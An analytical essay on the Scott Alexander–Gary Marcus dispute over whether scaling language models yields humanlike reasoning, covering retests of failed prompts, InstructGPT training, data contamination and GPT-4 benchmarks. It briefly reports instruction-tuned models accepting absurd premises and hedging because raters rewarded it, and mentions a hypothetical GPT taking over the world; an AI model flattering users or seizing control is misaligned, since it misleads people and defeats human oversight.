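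The newer model was considerably more consistent. When Davis and Marcus tried the lawyer story, the first 15 words of the answer were almost the same as in Alexander's. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* also reports that text-davinci-002 gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question repeatedly, often with more than 99 percent probability on each word. The selection problem remains even when models are consistent. If two students each get the same half of an exam right every time, but their halves differ, the second will look much better when given only the questions the first one missed.

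A fairer test of whether failures went away would use the 20 prompts that the original GPT-3 failed at both settings. The newer model got four right, or five if you count a reworded version of the story about Jack's top. Its answer to a rain-soaked sack of flour was now to buy new flour instead of trying to dry out the old, and another answer correctly kept George at a party. A third success was less convincing. Chloe goes to pet a cat that Alexander has pointed out to her, and the old model had written that she didn't know he had seen it. The new one wrote that she stepped in a puddle, without addressing what she knew.

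That is a repair rate of 20 to 25 percent, compared with Alexander's 75 percent. Even this estimate may be slightly high, since some of those prompts may have failed twice by chance. But it seems a more accurate measure of what had changed by June 2022, at least for the sort of story Marcus and Davis liked to write.

### How Marcus and Davis chose their questions

Marcus and Davis also had a selection problem. Before testing GPT-3, they tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of it, and threw out every prompt that got a reasonable answer, without recording how many. The 45 percent failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 failed at common sense. There might have been dozens of unrecorded successes for every failure on the list, as critics objected at the time.

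The screening also shows that retrying failures can produce passes even without a newer model. AI Dungeon had failed the prompts that survived the screening, but GPT-3, which was no newer than the model behind the game, passed 45 percent of the tests. Differences in settings may have contributed. In a discussion under *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one user complained that outsiders didn't know what AI Dungeon did to the model and that players sometimes picked the wrong version without realizing it.

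To their credit, Marcus and Davis disclosed all of this. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the list to measure progress. Two years later they used it that way themselves, in reply to someone who had just retried six items from it. The reply was reasonable, but their warning applies equally to the second tally.

Marcus and Davis also couldn't test GPT-3 as much as they wanted, because OpenAI never gave them the research access they had asked for. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the prompts for them. In their magazine article, Marcus and Davis (2020) said that this had limited them to a comparatively small number of examples. Marcus later compared the situation to a game of 20 questions, writing that it could produce a good hunch but that no single example was sure to hold up. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone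 in November 2021, and by June 2022 Davis could sign up and run tests himself.

Single examples were unreliable evidence because a tiny change to the prompt could change the answer. Marcus and Davis had asked GPT-3 how large a jury would be after a court released 38 of 60 potential jurors. It answered "twelve" and then rambled. When they discovered an extra space at the end of the prompt and removed it, GPT-3 gave the right answer, 22.

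Marcus and Davis could also be severe in their grading. In one prompt, a restaurant customer without a spoon tries to drink soup using his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask his neighbor to share a spoon. They failed this answer because "no one in a restaurant" does that, which is true, but the prompt already had the customer doing something people don't do.

### Bigger, or only better trained?

Alexander attributed the improvement to size and called the system he tested a bigger version of GPT-3. He didn't name it, but the close match between the two lawyer answers suggests it was text-davinci-002, the model Davis and Marcus used. OpenAI published no figure showing that this model had more parameters than the original GPT-3.

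It did publish evidence that instruction tuning could greatly improve answers without any increase in size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and changed only the training. They did it in three steps:

1. People wrote good responses to a variety of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
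2. People ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second model to predict which response people would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts. The second model scored the answers, and the researchers adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and still preferred it 71 percent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 some examples of good answers to imitate. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that this kind of training did more to make models helpful to users than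 a hundredfold increase in size.

These are ratings of helpfulness, mostly on writing and brainstorming, so they don't show that InstructGPT was better at reasoning. But the change in the dry-cleaner answer is what you would expect from the training. Ouyang and colleagues gave a similar example, a question about a piece of computer code. The original GPT-3 turned the question into a multiple-choice quiz. On other attempts it answered about half the time, so the larger problem was apparently getting it to answer at all.

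Instruction tuning might account for some of the remaining failures too. InstructGPT tended to accept false premises. When it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues suspected their training data contained too few such questions. They also thought raters had rewarded hedging. The newer GPT-3's advice to the lawyer has both faults, since it accepts the bathing suit and then hedges about it. Instruction tuning also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers reversed most, but not all, of the decline by mixing in some of the original kind of training. This side effect may be one reason for backsliding, though nobody has shown that it explains the frogs.

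Marcus called the newer model InstructGPT, which was only roughly right. OpenAI used that name for several models, and it had not trained this one, text-davinci-002, by the three-step method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and the discussion below it, OpenAI had trained the model to imitate responses written by people and responses from other models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI later classed it as GPT-3.5, a family of models trained on both text and code. So the model Alexander tested probably differed from the original GPT-3 in its basic training as well as its tuning, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which change had fixed which answer.

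Alexander's claim about size has better support on the nine GPT-2 prompts, because GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. An earlier informal test also helps rule out instruction tuning as the sole cause of the improvement. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong user described retrying Marcus's GPT-2 examples on GPT-3 before the tuned models existed. He told the model that it was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers silly questions clearly and correctly, and it handled all of the examples well. Asked how many cookies there were if each of two plates held one, it replied, "Two, of course." The larger model could evidently answer such questions once the prompt made clear that it should. To show that size had also fixed the six GPT-3 failures, Alexander would have needed a newer model that he knew was larger, preferably one that OpenAI had trained the same way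 as the old one.

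## Does a record of fixed failures show that scale leads to reasoning?

Even if size alone had fixed every failure on Marcus's lists in later models, Alexander would still have needed a further argument for the conclusion he cared about, that models might keep improving in the same way until they reasoned as well as people. Marcus also needed a further argument to show that, because every model so far had made silly mistakes, all of them lacked something.

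### Alexander's argument from the record

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a cycle that he thought kept repeating:

1. Somebody releases an AI system that does amazing things.
2. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks, and argues that these tasks require true intelligence rather than clever pattern-matching.
3. Months or years later, a bigger pattern-matcher does the tasks.
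4. The critics find slightly harder tasks that the bigger system fails, and argue that these are the ones that require true intelligence.
5. The cycle starts again.

Alexander wrote that a new Marcus post about AI's limits now worried him, much as he would worry if a billionaire investor announced that recessions had become impossible. If a critic keeps naming tasks that he says require true intelligence, and pattern-matchers keep doing them soon afterwards, the next task he names deserves less trust. But his mistakes don't show how far the models will go, just as a run of false alarms about a crash doesn't show that the stock market will rise forever.

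Alexander's second post gave a reason to think the cycle might continue to human level. He imagined a benchmark containing every reasoning problem you might ask a person, on which GPT-2 scored 20 percent and GPT-3 scored 40 percent. Marcus agreed that each GPT had been better than the last, and he hadn't named a kind of problem that no GPT would ever solve. Alexander asked why, then, some later GPT shouldn't score 100 percent.

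He also compared the models with the brain. In round numbers, GPT-2 had 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 100 billion. For the brain, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten, the responsible answer was that nobody knew how to make the calculation, and "the irresponsible answer is 100 trillion". On that figure, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and could reason a little, and GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. He found it bizarre to conclude from this that no such model would ever match a brain.

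That is a good reply to anyone who thinks GPT-3's failures rule out the scaling hypothesis, but it is a much weaker reason to expect scaling to succeed, even on Alexander's own numbers. GPT-3 was a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and the brain is a thousand times larger than GPT-3, which is a step one and a half times as large on a logarithmic scale. If each hundredfold increase adds 20 points, a brain-sized GPT scores 70 percent. If each one instead removes a quarter of the remaining errors, as the step from 80 percent wrong to 60 percent wrong did, it scores 61 percent. A perfect score requires a model a thousand times larger than the brain under the first rule, and no model reaches one under the second. Alexander made up the scores, so these results aren't forecasts, but they show that a model could improve steadily until it was the size of a brain and still fall short of human level.

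Such a model would also be very expensive to train. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak noted that training costs were growing roughly with the square of model size, so a model 100 times larger cost 10,000 times as much. By that rule, a brain-sized GPT would cost a million times as much as GPT-3.

An average score can also hide a kind of problem on which the models make no progress. Suppose a tenth of the problems require an understanding of causes that no GPT will ever have. Scores could still rise from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 percent before stopping at 90, and nobody could predict that limit from the first two scores.

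### Pattern-matching and world models

Alexander took Marcus to be arguing that GPT's mistakes show it can't model the world, and that it won't be able to until someone works out how to add that ability. He answered that people don't have world models in such a neat sense either. He thinks a world model is very deep pattern-matching that works well. In his view, the brain starts by predicting simple patterns, then builds layers of more abstract ones, until some layers behave roughly like formal logic.

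His evidence came mostly from biology. When one part of the brain dies, another can often take over its job, which suggests that much of the tissue is general-purpose. People's brains have a fairly consistent area for reading, although writing is too recent for such an area to have evolved. He thought the roughly five million years separating humans from chimpanzees had been long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain, but too short for it to produce a fundamentally new design.

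This makes it plausible that a large, general-purpose network could learn to model the world, but it doesn't show that predicting text is the right training. Children also learn by looking, touching and moving, and Alexander granted that they aren't blank slates. He was near 50-50 on the whole theory and allowed that the prefrontal cortex might be "magic" after all.

Alexander pointed out that people also make GPT-like mistakes. A five-year-old he tried on Marcus's questions scored 73 percent, against 63 percent for GPT-3 (consistent with 11 and 9.5 points on his fifteen prompts). He also quoted the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. The man wouldn't say what color the bears there were, because he had only ever seen black ones. Marcus objected that this answered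 a straw man, since AGI is supposed to do better than people where people are weak, and nobody would applaud a machine for getting its sums wrong. That is a fair standard for engineers, but the child's score is still a problem for his diagnosis. She is only one child, but she presumably has the basic machinery for modeling the world, and she missed about a quarter of the questions.

Alexander had a fallback argument in case he was wrong about all of this. If a future GPT took over the world, alien archaeologists might decide that it had only been matching patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great, but it would still have taken over. This is a sensible point about danger, but falling back on it means giving up the claim that scale leads to humanlike reasoning.

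By February 2026, Alexander could draw on research into what happens inside a model. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he argued that critics confuse the goal of training with the machinery that training produces. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about reproducing. Similarly, a network trained to predict the next word needn't work by looking up which words usually follow which. His example was an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares this with the length of the line by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve.

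A next-word predictor can therefore learn something very like counting, which is strong evidence against the crudest version of the critics' view but weaker evidence against Marcus. He was asking about trophies, keys and dead cows, whereas the number of characters in a line is a fact about the text itself. Finding one good mechanism is also not much evidence of how many of a model's other answers rest on equally good ones. Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that this criticism is wrong on some readings and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined it clearly. The term "world model" is ambiguous in the same way. Language models do represent some things internally, but they may still lack a model of the physical and social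 world good enough to rely on.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus thought Alexander should have asked whether the same general kinds of failure could be replicated, rather than whether the specific strings of text that Marcus and Davis had tried still caused them. He noted that other people kept running into the same kinds of failure on their own. Alexander had found DALL-E 2 hard to steer in the ways that Marcus and Davis had worried about. Researchers at AI21 had found many similar errors, several of them about time, such as a system giving old information more weight than newer, more relevant information. Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He wrote that GPT-4 would still break, though perhaps it would take three paragraphs instead of one.

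A system can improve at every step without acquiring a causal model. For example, a program could predict high tide at a harbor by finding the most similar day in its records. Each extra year of records would make it more accurate, though it would contain nothing about the moon or gravity. If a new breakwater then changed the tides, the program would keep giving the old times, despite its excellent record of improvement until then.

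Marcus called the models' failures evidence, not proof, but he thought the evidence was fairly good because so much money had already been spent on scaling. He wrote that researchers had already given the idea "a really good look", and that very few projects of any kind had ever had more money to spend. But the size of the budget strengthens the evidence only if the hypothesis implied that this much money should have been enough.

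### Pinker and Aaronson

Pinker and Aaronson debated much the same question later that month on Aaronson's blog. Pinker began by separating two questions. Cognitive scientists ask whether people think the way GPT-3 does, while engineers ask whether scaling is the way to build better AI. AI could outdo people without thinking like them, just as an airplane can outdo a bird without flying like one.

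On the cognitive science question, Pinker thought Marcus and Davis were right to keep inventing new tests, because scientists refine their methods as they learn more and don't settle an empirical question with a single benchmark. He also had evidence that didn't depend on a list of blunders. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk pretty well after three years. Baby talk is nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. Hearing children of deaf parents don't pick up speech from radio and television, so children seem to need a social setting that GPT-3 didn't have. This is good evidence that GPT-3 doesn't learn language as a child does, but it doesn't rule out a machine reaching the same ability much less efficiently.

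Pinker doubted that "general intelligence" meant anything. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules.

Aaronson thought that both sides accepted nearly the same facts about GPT-3 but disagreed over which to emphasize. Both found it astonishing and called it only a text predictor, but one side stressed its limits, including that it would go along with any absurd premise, while the other stressed how astonishing it was. He saw the real disagreement in Pinker's doubts about general intelligence, and replied that an AI that produced whatever Einstein would have produced, a thousand times faster, would surely count as superintelligent.

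Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including world politics, and that speed is little help in searching the enormous space of possible theories. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", since he had already stipulated an AI as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through that space. Davis suggested in a comment that a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin would, if sped up a thousandfold, produce thousands of mediocre papers. In another comment, which *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) reprints, Davis called it a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity, and saw very little reason to think that Jane Austen's gifts had anything in common with those of the mathematician Ramanujan.

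If Pinker and Davis are right, it is misleading to describe GPT-3 as some fraction of the way to human intelligence. But Alexander's imagined benchmark doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Scaling only has to improve performance on every kind of problem in the test, whatever those kinds have in common. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, made a similar objection to the basketball example when he pointed out that the same player can work out a strategy under either set of rules. Researchers can measure whether performance improves on every kind of problem, and DeepMind's results with Gopher had already shown how uneven the improvement could be.

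Aaronson expected the engineering question to become much clearer by the end of the decade. The things he listed to watch included whether models learned to reject absurd premises, stopped contradicting themselves and produced original mathematical proofs. To explain why the argument was so heated, he compared it to the start of the pandemic. In February 2020, serious people felt a duty to explain why a naive extrapolation of the virus's growth had to be wrong, and in March they wished they had started preparing sooner. He placed himself at about February 26. The analogy explains how reasonable people could start close together and end up far apart, but it doesn't show whether extrapolating AI progress is right. Aaronson himself noted that people who stayed calm about the Y2K computer bug had been right.

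### Why both patterns were to be expected

An observation favors one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under that hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if scale is enough ÷ probability if it isn't)

Alexander expected new models to fix many old errors, and Marcus more or less did too. Suppose the chance of a new model doing this is 95 percent if scale is enough and 90 percent if it isn't. Someone who was 50 percent confident that scale is enough should then move to 51 percent. After five such rounds they would be at about 57 percent, and that treats the rounds as independent, which they aren't.

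The critics' discovery of new errors is no more informative. Anyone who keeps looking will find errors in an imperfect system, and both men predicted that GPT-4 would be imperfect. A GPT-4 that made no mistakes would have been powerful evidence for Alexander, and one no better than GPT-3 would have been good evidence for Marcus. Each man instead cited a result that the other also expected.

### Counting the attempts

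A better question is how hard a critic has to look. If a model gets a share p of a critic's prompts wrong, and the prompts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To make that chance 95 percent, the critic needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) prompts, rounded up:

| Error rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 0.5 percent | 598 |

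In all three cases, the critic can eventually publish one ridiculous answer, and a reader who sees only that answer can't tell whether the model fails half the time or a hundred times less often.

In Marcus's proposed one-day bet on GPT-4, someone who tried one prompt a minute for eight hours would get through 480 prompts. They should find about 240 failures at an error rate of 50 percent, about 24 at 5 percent, and two or three at 0.5 percent. Marcus would probably have won at either 50 or 5 percent, so the result would probably not have distinguished between two models of very different reliability. A bet on the number of failures per hundred attempts would have been much more informative.

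Marcus has since accepted the principle. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025), he wrote that he had needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear errors in pictures drawn by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that this would be "much harder" once real AGI existed. He predicted that such errors would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. But he didn't say how many pictures had come out right during that hour, which is needed to calculate an error rate. He and Davis hadn't kept that number when they screened their GPT-3 prompts, either.

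The error rate in the formula is the rate on the critic's own prompts. Marcus and Davis are good at finding weak spots, so their rate will be higher than an ordinary user's. The comparison between an old model and a new one is still fair if the same people spend the same time on both and record every attempt. The prompts also need to be really different from each other, because 59 versions of the story about the dry cleaner would be closer to one attempt than to 59.

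Even a large fall in the error rate could have happened because the developers trained the new model on the critics' published questions. Marcus raised this possibility, known as data contamination, in 2025 and complained that Alexander hadn't considered it at all. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that it was trivial to show GPT-4o succeeding on other prompts of about the same difficulty. That is the right kind of answer, because a model that has only memorized the published questions should do worse on new ones that are equally hard. Marcus said he had found such a drop in performance, but his new prompts were also more complicated, so the extra difficulty could have caused it.

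Fresh questions can also help test for world models. A tester can take a familiar story and alter a detail that changes the answer, as the breakwater changed the tides. The two men's views do imply different results on such questions. If Marcus is right, larger models should keep improving on familiar situations but stay bad at altered or unusual ones. If Alexander is right, that gap should shrink as models grow, until it is no wider than it is for people. To test this properly, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in size.

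It helps to fix the test and the human standard beforehand. Alexander tried to do this with a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether Marcus could still get language models to make egregious errors in 2028. The answer is yes if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Tricks resembling hacking don't count. In October 2025, traders put the chance at 43 percent.

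The chatbot has to fail at least half the time, so a single unlucky answer doesn't count, and the comparison with a teenager sets a human standard. Traders still argued about the terms. One wondered whether moving eight disks between pegs, a puzzle that takes at least 255 moves, is something a teenager could do or something a teenager would do. A larger problem is that the market question sets no limit on the search for failures. If only one obvious question in a thousand reliably makes the chatbot fail, a few determined people could still find three of them, and the answer would be yes even for a system that had become very reliable.

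### Who moved the goalposts?

In the fourth step of his cycle, Alexander implicitly accuses critics of choosing a new test whenever a machine passes the old one. He made the accusation openly in 2025 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, where he mourned the critics' last set of goalposts in a heading. Marcus had already answered it in June 2022, writing that the goalposts had never moved and were all in *Rebooting AI*, which he and Davis had sent to press in 2019 before they had heard of GPT-2.

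The book's date does show that Marcus didn't invent his demands to suit GPT-3's weaknesses. He and Davis even took one of the test questions, a story about buying Jack a top, from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak, who had used it in 1972. But a demand that machines understand causes doesn't set much of a standard until someone attaches a test to it, and the tests did change. In 2020 Marcus presented GPT-2's trouble with trophies and cookies as a sign that the whole approach was failing. When a later model could count them, he said that individual prompts weren't the point.

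A critic of reliability may fairly care more about failures than successes, because one bad answer is enough to refute the claim that a system is reliable and one good answer can't establish it. That reasoning doesn't extend to the claim that scaling won't work. If a correct answer about the trophies wasn't going to count in favor of scaling, the wrong answer shouldn't have counted so heavily against it.

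Alexander's position is at least as flexible. He holds that understanding is just the matching of deep enough patterns, so he can attribute a model's successes to deeper patterns and its failures to patterns that aren't deep enough yet. In the same 2025 post he admitted that GPT-4o still got a very complicated picture wrong. He guessed, but said he couldn't prove, that it had run into something like the limits of human working memory. He thought the solution might be an ability to plan, which could emerge from scaling or be added by hand. If developers added it by hand, Marcus could reasonably claim part of the credit.

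By 2026 Alexander was arguing that his forecasts might hold up even if Marcus was right about scale. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again, to the transformer, the network design behind every GPT, which was then nine years old. In his version, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next discovery of that size is 9/(9 + t), which gives a 25 percent chance of one within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. He also expected AI companies to find a new method soon after scaling stopped working, and progress to resume at about the old rate. A rule of thumb applied to a single nine-year gap is weak evidence for any date. If he is right that progress would continue either way, continued progress is no longer evidence that scale is enough.

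## What did GPT-4 change?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months after Alexander and Marcus wrote down their expectations. It could answer the questions on Alexander's list, but within weeks people found other simple questions that it got wrong. Both men had expected both results. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, so it was hard to tell whether size was responsible for the improvement.

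On most standard tests, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, the family that included text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave these results, among others:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense about everyday events) | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6% | 87.5% |
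| GSM-8K (grade-school math) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
| AMC 10 (high-school math contest) | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 |

HellaSwag and WinoGrande are the benchmarks closest to what Marcus and Davis had been testing. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers on HellaSwag and about one-third fewer on WinoGrande. It scored six points lower on the AMC 10, which is the value of one right answer.

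In Communications of the ACM, Marcus called GPT-4 both amazing and a failure. He thought it was clearly better than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but "only quantitatively better", with much the same limits. That is a strange complaint from someone who cares mainly about reliability, since reliability is a matter of degree. A system that makes a third as many mistakes is much more reliable, even though it may still lack a world model.

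### The fifteen prompts again

Soon after the release, one of Alexander's readers gave GPT-4 all fifteen prompts from his first June 2022 post and reported that it got them all right. The reader described them as problems that had exposed GPT-3's failures, but nine were GPT-2's failures, and Alexander had already marked nine of the fifteen answers as right in 2022. The new successes were on the prompts about the lost keys, the broken bottle and Jack's top, plus the three about Trenton, the anvil and the lawyer's bathing suit, where Alexander had found the earlier answers doubtful or half right.

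The reader also graded the answers, though anyone could check them. Before the test, GPT-4 was told to complete each prompt in 50 words or less, mostly to save time. The limit may have helped, since the newer GPT-3 had sometimes spoiled a good answer by continuing to write. The instruction also made clear that the unfinished stories were an exercise.

A better test would have repeated all 80 prompts that Davis and Marcus ran in June 2022, including those the older models had passed. Davis's list in *Reports on Informal Experiments* includes no such test. Its first entry on GPT-4, from August 2023, is a study with Aaronson on math and science problems.

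Other people objected that GPT-4 had almost certainly seen Marcus's questions during training, and suggested rewording them. Somebody who reworded a couple said that GPT-4 did just as well, and that it couldn't name Marcus's original prompts when asked. This is slight evidence against the objection, but a couple of questions is a small sample, and a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

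Marcus himself pointed to a different weakness. He wrote on Twitter that there was "zero doubt" GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, but that it couldn't understand the word "third". One person then asked GPT-4 for the third letter of the third word of the question itself, which began "What is the third letter". The third word is "the", so the answer is "e". GPT-4 took the third word to be "third" and answered "i", and the person asking didn't notice the mistake. But GPT-4 could pick out the third item in a list, and reportedly the third digit of the third three-digit prime. A likelier explanation than Marcus's is that language models receive text in fragments, which makes it hard for them to track individual letters and positions.

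### How published questions get into training data

Data contamination could happen in three steps:

1. A critic publishes a prompt along with the model's silly answer, and other writers copy both.
2. A developer collects web text to train the next model, and the collection includes some of those pages.
3. During training, the software adjusts the model's parameters so that each word on a page becomes more likely to follow the words before it.

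Taken literally, the third step should teach the model the wrong answer. Training on a page that quotes GPT-3's story about drinking cranberry juice makes the model slightly more likely to end the story with "You are now dead." The model can learn a better ending from the page only if the page contains one, or a clue to one. Some pages did contain better answers: Marcus and Davis had pointed out that you could turn the dining table on its side or take its legs off instead of sawing the door in half, and Alexander's post quoted the newer GPT-3's good answers. But GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to an OpenAI video cited in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, so there was little time for Alexander's June post to get into the data.

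A model might also learn that an answer is wrong from a page that only makes fun of it. This would count against Marcus's comparison of GPT-3's method to cutting and pasting, because the model would have to understand the joke.

A developer can avoid wrong answers by writing the right ones and adding them to the training data. Some people suspected OpenAI of doing this before the dispute began. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once answered with inventive nonsense about corn, krill and oil prices, but by March 2022 it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The repetition looks suspicious, but text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, also repeated itself on questions that no critic had published.

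OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. OpenAI had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice questions that come with GSM-8K, which makes the jump from 57 to 92 percent harder to interpret. For the professional and academic exams, OpenAI also scored GPT-4 without the questions it had seen in training, and reported the lower score.

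Nobody outside the company could repeat these checks. *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* (2023), which tested whether GPT-4 could improve the design of neural networks, noted that the model might have remembered the published benchmarks. The researchers couldn't rule out this contamination, although earlier studies had often found that it made only a limited difference to scores. They suggested building private benchmarks kept off the internet.

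### Changing a familiar question

Another approach is to alter a familiar question so that a remembered answer no longer works. Davis and Marcus's June 2022 test included four versions of the cranberry juice story, each with a different liquid. Text-davinci-002 gave a sensible continuation for bleach, in which the drinker tastes it and spits it out, and did nearly as well with lubricant. But it wrote that the juice with suntan lotion "still smells and tastes the same", while the drink with grape juice was "not going to taste great". A model that understood the situation should have described suntan lotion as at least as unpleasant as grape juice.

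In early 2023, Davis and Marcus discussed a more famous case in *How Not to Test GPT-3*, for Communications of the ACM. Michal Kosinski of Stanford had reported that GPT-3 passed tests of theory of mind, the understanding of what others know and believe. In a typical test, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and a child has to say where the owner will look for it. Scientific articles had cited the two classic papers on these tests more than 11,000 times, and at least seven Wikipedia articles described them. Davis and Marcus tried a story in which Mark moves Anne's bookmark. ChatGPT failed to infer that Anne would expect to find it where she had left it. It also had her start reading at the bookmark's new page, even though moving the bookmark hadn't changed how much she had read.

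They advised testers never to use well-known puzzles, and asked companies to let users mark questions as off limits for training. They also invited readers to add new failures to their online collection, though this made those failures likely to end up in the next model's training data.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered familiar tasks much more systematically. They took eleven tasks that language models were good at and changed a rule in each, so that the same method would lead to a different answer. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has only memorized ordinary sums can't do the second. Other tasks used a programming language that numbered list items from one instead of zero, chess with the knights and bishops swapped,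 guitars with retuned strings, and logic problems whose premises contradicted common sense.

A model could fail a task because it hadn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to each task to check whether it had. For the base 9 task, they asked which number came next (after 18 comes 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

GPT-4 still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals, as did GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. The models usually beat random guessing, but their accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to draw objects, 99 percent of the programs were valid for upright objects, compared with 62 to 75 percent for flipped or rotated ones. Asking the models to think step by step usually helped but didn't close the gap. GPT-4 also got better at unusual addition when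 it saw more worked examples, but the gains were shrinking by 16, the most it was shown.

The altered tasks may have been a little harder in themselves, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary arithmetic but much rarer. Base 16 even needs six extra digits. It seems clear that the models relied partly on having seen similar sums before.

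But models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one too, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They suspected that people could handle the altered tasks if given enough time, but didn't test this. Most people would probably make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, so it isn't clear how large a gap between the two versions should count against a model.

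The study couldn't test whether the gap shrinks as models grow, as Alexander's view implies, because the developers hadn't disclosed the models' sizes. Comparisons between the models gave mixed results. On a task about compass directions, GPT-4 scored highest under the ordinary rules, but its score fell the most when the directions changed.

In a 2024 study called GSM-Symbolic, Apple researchers altered the grade-school math problems in GSM-8K. Models' scores tended to slip when only the numbers changed, and dropped much further, by up to 65 percent, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, cited an Apple paper on reasoning as support for his old argument that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training data.

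### The bet that Alexander declined

The one-day bet Marcus offered in June 2022 applied only if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3, with more data. Alexander turned the bet down, so nobody had to decide whether GPT-4 qualified. GPT-4 was still a transformer that predicted the next fragment of text, but it also accepted images, and OpenAI wouldn't describe its architecture in any detail.

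Marcus would almost certainly have won. OpenAI itself wrote that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts and makes reasoning errors. For xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, the blogger asked GPT-4 whether you could eat soup with a fork, a question close to one on Davis and Marcus's list. GPT-4 sensibly suggested borrowing a spoon or drinking from the bowl. It also suggested scooping up the soup with the fork, or wrapping foil around the prongs to make a spoon. The blogger called the last two ideas absurd, but a reader disagreed, and the foil might well work.

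The blogger then gave GPT-4 a thousand sets of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Its answer matched the most common human choice 63 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 55 percent, with the advantage of a majority vote over three attempts. Guessing would score 33 percent, and the best possible score was about 92 percent. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, people picked the banana peel, while GPT-4 picked the anchor because it was heavy. These questions have no correct answers, so GPT-4's choice was odd but not wrong. People had also seen pictures of the objects, while GPT-4 had only their names. The experiment shows that GPT-4 sorted things differently from people, but not that it lacked common sense.

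In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) based his conclusion on 21 varied reasoning problems, though he also called the improvement over GPT-3.5 "genuinely impressive". Twenty-one problems are plenty under the terms of the bet, but they are little help in estimating how often GPT-4 failed on problems that a skeptic hadn't picked.

### Marcus's seven predictions

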